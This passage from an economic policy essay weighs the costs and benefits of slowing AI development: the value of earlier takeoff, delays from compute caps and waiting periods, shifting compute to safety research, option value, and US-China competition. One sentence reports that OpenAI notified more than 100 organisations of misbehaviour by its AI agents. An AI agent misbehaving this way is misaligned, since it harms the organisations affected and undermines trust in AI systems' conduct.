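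If compute stopped growing during the pause, the company would finish the full 12 months late. A long halt would probably slow that growth at least somewhat. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates that if compute grew half as fast, so would AI's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. This estimate assumes that algorithms improve only as fast as companies' compute for experiments allows, which rules out AI rapidly improving itself through software alone.

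Catching up after a slowdown reduces its economic cost but can defeat its purpose. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* warns that a pause that ends before the most dangerous period may not lengthen that period, and may even shorten it. It recommends limits that governments can adjust, such as caps that rise over time. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, also thinks it would be a blunder to halt AI and resume in a worse position. Leicht distinguishes this from pacing, in which governments keep choosing how fast AI develops.

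### The value of one year in RAND's model

Sytsma also estimates the value of reaching takeoff one year sooner, where takeoff is the year when agents become able to copy themselves. Sytsma moves each simulated path one year earlier from takeoff onwards, so people get 2031's output in 2030, and so on until 2045, then discounts the extra output and compares it with 2025 GDP.

| Discount rate | Median value of one year | 5th percentile | 95th percentile |
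|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 70% of a year's GDP | 30% | 590% |
| 8% | 60% | 20% | 380% |
| 12% | 40% | 20% | 230% |

At a discount rate of 8 percent, the median cost is about 5 percent of GDP for each month of slowdown, or $1.4 trillion for the United States.

These figures apply to a world where developers have solved AI alignment and no rival country exists. They exclude everything after 2045, so they are too low if the gap in growth lasts longer. Sytsma adds that they leave out the possibility that rushing might compromise the safety work that the good outcomes depend on.

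The method also overstates the value of an earlier takeoff, because it brings forward ordinary growth unrelated to agents. If takeoff came in 2028, ordinary growth of 1.8 percent a year would alone produce a value of about 18 percent of GDP. That is almost a third of the median value at an 8 percent discount rate, and nearly all of the 5th-percentile value.

Sytsma uses the monthly figure to estimate how long a delay for safety could be justified. A very cautious planner values having agents until 2045 at 1.2 years of output. Dividing that by 5 percent of a year's output per month gives 24 months, and Sytsma concludes that longer delays would cost more than the safety benefits needed to justify giving up agents. But a two-year delay cannot cost the same planner as much as having no agents before 2045, because the delayed economy still has agents for most of that time. The calculation divides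 a cautious planner's valuation by a median monthly figure that makes no allowance for risk.

### How long each measure would delay AI

The cost of a slowdown depends on how long it delays AI, which can differ greatly from how long the restriction lasts. The AI Futures Project has estimated the delay from several measures. Its staff expect that without a deliberate slowdown, AI will probably be able to do all AI research by itself sometime in 2027 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*).

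Larsen and Dean estimate that their 15 percent cap on capabilities research would cause a delay of about a year. Amodei's proposed speed limit, which would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones, would cause a shorter delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. This estimate generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, which would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks respectively if it stayed in place throughout. Anthropic also postponed a training run by six weeks, but its other research continued, and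 Lifland's model puts the delay to dangerous capabilities at only 2 to 3 days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low.

The table converts these estimates into lost output, assuming that faster growth is delayed by the same amount. For the waiting periods, it uses the delay in automating white-collar work, which matters more for output than automating AI research.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Later output is lower by, with growth of 5.8 against 2.0% | With growth of 30 against 5% |
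|---|---|---|---|
| 15 percent cap on capabilities compute | About a year | 3.6% | 19% |
| Waiting 60 to 90 days before using new models for AI research | 3.5 to 5 months | 1.1 to 1.5% | 6 to 9% |
| Waiting 14 days | About 4 weeks | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| Postponing one training run by six weeks | 2 to 3 days | 0.02 to 0.03% | 0.1 to 0.2% |

None of these measures would cost more than about a fifth of later output, even with extremely fast growth.

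*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much a waiting period for each new AI model would delay superintelligence. A 60-day wait delays it by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are short because research continues with the best model that has finished its waiting period, which is only slightly worse than the newest one. Amodei hoped that pacing would gain "even an extra year or two", but Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals would not.

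Lifland and Dean (2026) find in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* that a compute cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period has more of its effect later. They would ideally combine the two.

The cheapest slowdowns may also be too short to make AI safe. Lifland writes that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, and does not think researchers are within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligence. If the slowdown had to last ten years, it would reduce later output by 31 percent at the lower growth rates and 88 percent at the higher ones.

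### Taking compute from customers or from research

How much a slowdown improves safety depends partly on how companies use their compute. In Gan's starting case, capabilities research gets 50 percent of compute, customers get 45 percent and safety research gets 5 percent. More compute for safety has to come from customers or from capabilities research, and Gan compares how much each option reduces the risk of catastrophe for a given loss of services to customers.

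If customers give up the compute, every new capability still arrives on time, but people get less use out of AI in the meantime. If capabilities research gives it up, better models arrive later. Customers also wait longer for the end of the period, when capabilities research no longer needs its compute and they might be able to use it. In return, safety researchers have more time before each new capability arrives. At the allocation Gan examines, each unit of compute taken from capabilities research reduces risk by 25 percent more than a unit taken from customers.

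Whether it is better to take compute from customers or from capabilities research depends on how much compute customers can use once the period ends. If they can immediately use everything that capabilities research frees, their share rises to 95 percent. Delaying the end of the period then loses a lot of value, so it is better to take compute from customers. If their share stays at 45 percent, they lose little from delay, and it is better to take compute from capabilities research. The better option changes at a share of 63.5 percent.

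Shifting compute from customers to safety research could greatly reduce risk without delaying any capability. Gan's best plan of this kind gives safety research more than a third of all compute at first and lowers that share to 5 percent by halfway through the capability gains. Safety research is most valuable early on, because early findings protect people for the rest of the period. Customers lose services worth about two months of their average use during the period, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent. If the chance starts at 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent.

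These risk figures are based on an example from the AI Futures Project, and Gan does not present them as estimates. Gan also set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent.

The dividing line depends on how much compute capabilities research uses and how quickly extra AI use loses value. If research uses more than 64 percent of compute, taking compute from it does less economic harm than taking it from customers, whatever customers can use, because moving a small part of such a large share causes little delay. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73 percent of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. That includes free users and internal work, so the share for research alone could be below 64 percent. If extra AI use loses value faster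 than Gan assumes, taking compute from customers hurts them more, and taking it from research becomes the less harmful option.

Gan measures the services AI customers receive and leaves out any effect on growth in the rest of the economy. If general autonomous AI would bring transformative growth, delay would cost much more than Gan estimates, and the case for taking compute from customers would be stronger. Larsen and Dean's plan would instead give customers more compute during the slowdown.

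### The value of waiting

In Keep The Future Human, Aguirre argues that there is "an enormous asymmetric benefit in waiting versus rushing". People can build AGI later, once they know how to do so safely, and almost everyone will still benefit from whatever it offers that tools cannot. But if they rush and lose control, they may never get another chance. Economists call the value of postponing an irreversible choice "option value".

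Suppose only output matters, and full-speed development has a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe that reduces output to zero. With annual growth of 5.8 percent at full speed and 2.0 percent during a delay, a two-year delay raises expected output if it lowers that chance to 14 percent or less. With rates of 30 and 5 percent, the same delay lowers expected output even if it removes the risk entirely, because it reduces later output by 35 percent.

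That second result mostly shows the limits of counting output, which treats a 35 percent cut in the income of an extremely rich society as worse than a one in five chance that the society ceases to exist. The delay makes people wait about 1.6 years longer to reach any given income, while extinction means they never reach it. Aguirre's argument is strong when the loss is measured in time, even if the lost output is large.

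One weakness is that the people who would benefit after a slowdown are not all the same people who would benefit without one. Amodei wrote that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and every year of delay in medicine would bring similar losses. Aguirre's claim about "almost everyone" would hold only if the delay were short.

A slowdown also has to make AI safer to be worthwhile. In Gan's model, half of the risk at full speed builds up month by month while dangerous models exist, and slower progress lengthens that period. If safety research is less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes, slowing capabilities research without adding to safety research raises the total risk. A strict halt before AI reaches dangerous capabilities would largely avoid this problem, but researchers would then have to learn how to align powerful models without any to study.

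### Whether a temporary slowdown would end

Aguirre would wait until AGI is "guaranteed safe and beneficial", and Lifland until people know "with high confidence" how to build dangerous AI safely. Neither sets a date. If researchers never meet the chosen condition, the delay becomes permanent, and the share of AI's economic gains that is kept falls to the low figures for an economy that never gets general autonomous AI.

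Even a small chance that the slowdown never ends matters. If AI raises growth from 2.0 to 5.8 percent, a two-year delay keeps 87 percent of the gain after 20 years. A one in ten chance that the slowdown never ends lowers the expected share to 79 percent, an additional loss more than half as large as the loss from the delay itself.

Public support for a slowdown could outlast the safety problem. In *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, the blogger josefely (2026) quotes a poll in which 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast. josefely notes that many people who favour slowing down worry about ordinary problems such as job losses, which better alignment would not solve. But firms would press hard to end a costly restriction, and a fixed cap on compute weakens as training methods improve. A slowdown may be as likely to end too early as too late.

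### Whether rivals would slow down too

The other main reply to Aguirre is that a country can keep its options open only if its rivals wait too. Amodei opposes a pause partly for this reason. Lifland agrees that the US lead over China is far shorter than the slowdown that safety requires, but he would still pause as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the US is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused, the US would resume development as slowly as it could without falling behind.

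In an October 2026 essay for the research group Forethought, Parrack argues that the US has room to slow down even while it competes with China. The argument depends on the US having about nine times as much AI compute as China, which Parrack considers more important than a lead of a few months in research. A leading US company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. Research doesn't speed up in proportion to compute, but with equally capable AI, the US company might still do research about 1.9 times as fast. It could therefore match China's pace with a fraction of its compute and use the rest for safety and security.

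The US could also run about nine times as many AI workers as China if the two countries' models were roughly equally good. If China put half of its compute into research and a US company matched that amount, the US would have about 17 times as much compute left for everything else as China. As in Larsen and Dean's plan, compute not used for research would go to the economy.

Parrack also doubts that a slower pace would lose much time. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and the company had notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. A steadier pace might avoid such setbacks. It would also give US companies time to protect their models from theft.

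Parrack says the case could fail if China pooled its compute while US companies kept theirs separate, if US limits on chip exports broke down, or if the US accidentally slowed down too much and lost its lead. The argument also applies only to slowing research while people continue to use AI. In a long halt by the US alone, China could eventually develop general autonomous AI, and nine times as many older AI workers would be a poor substitute if they still needed people for bottleneck tasks.

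If one country slows down and others don't, the economic effect is harder to predict than the strategic one. Sytsma's model covers a single economy, so it cannot show whether the country that slowed down would fall permanently behind or catch up by importing AI. If it could import AI, it would lose less output than an estimate based only on the length of the delay suggests, but its economy would depend on a rival's AI.
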